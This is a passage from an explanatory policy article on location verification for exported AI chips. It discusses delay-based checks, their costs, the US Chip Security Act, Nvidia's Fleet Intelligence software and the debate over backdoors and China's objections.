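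That is a good result for a small sample, but far from a working check. Nobody knows yet whether the patterns survive transport, heat or years of use, or whether they stay distinct among a million chips. Timing is a bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a round trip between Kuala Lumpur and Beijing adds only 43.5 milliseconds, or 1.5%. An owner who made the program run 1.5% faster could hide the whole distance. Tee and Happel raise the general problem and call for further attempts to break the method.

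Cost is a smaller issue. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that argued for delay-based checks, estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Even $12.5 million is about 2.5% of the value of the servers that allegedly left for China in a few weeks of 2025.

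Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are more guarded in *Tracking AI Chips*. They call the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and conclude that delay checks, backed by physical inspections, are the most robust option. They expect the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but think its shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate.

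### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some check of this kind compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the negotiators needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 5 December, Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

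Eastland says the act requires the Commerce Department to demand either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one acceptable mechanism, so the department could satisfy the law with the kind of visit for which Company-1 allegedly prepared replicas. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so owners could prepare beforehand. The objection is sound, though the department could still choose surprise visits.

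The 2025 bill required location verification within 180 days, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The March version allows a year. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

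That duty might matter more than the technology, because it would require a company to report its suspicions even when it could not prove them. The duty could cover cases like the refused boxes at Megaspeed.

### Nvidia's software and its objections

Nvidia has built much of what the act's supporters want, but has resisted a requirement to use it. In December 2025 it confirmed that it was developing fleet-monitoring software that could estimate a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that an Nvidia official compared the software's precision to that of other internet-based services. That is usually precise enough to identify the country a chip is in.

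NVIDIA stressed that customers would install the software by choice, and wrote that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted at the time that a smuggler's customer would not volunteer to install it.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not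 respond to requests for comment. Both statements could be true, since a company can be able to build a feature and still doubt that it would work on millions of chips against determined opponents. However, Nvidia had already demonstrated the feature to customers, which weakens the case for calling it infeasible.

Nvidia partly gave way on 30 November 2026. It will now require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to run the Fleet Intelligence software, and it will check customers' sites after delivery. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the software monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

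Companies may have a commercial incentive to install the software. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would do so if it helped customers get licences.

The new requirement would not have applied to the American companies that bought the hardware in several of the known cases. Letting Nvidia verify the customers it profits from also creates a conflict of interest, and CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers. In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told senators he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling".

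### Backdoors and Beijing

Opponents of mandatory features worry that any feature that lets an outsider query a chip will give hackers another way in. CSIS raises a related concern, that embedded controls could make foreign buyers trust American technology less. The strength of the objection depends on what the feature can do. Nvidia's program is open source, so outsiders can inspect it, and read-only, so it cannot change how a GPU works. A mechanism that could shut a GPU down would be far more dangerous if hackers gained control of it. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

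A separate objection is that a chip's location reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A delay check would show the GPU in Singapore in either case. The objection is correct, and no location system will detect Chinese customers renting servers in Johor. This supports separate rules on renting, which the United States now has, but does little to weaken the case for finding GPUs that have physically gone to China.

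China's government objected before any such feature had reached customers. In the summer of 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. The regulator did not name the experts in that statement, and Nvidia denies that its chips have these functions. The accusation still matters commercially, because a Chinese company choosing between Nvidia and Huawei has to consider whether Washington might one day add such functions.

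Foster has given that worry some support. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that next year he will propose a stricter bill that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before going online.
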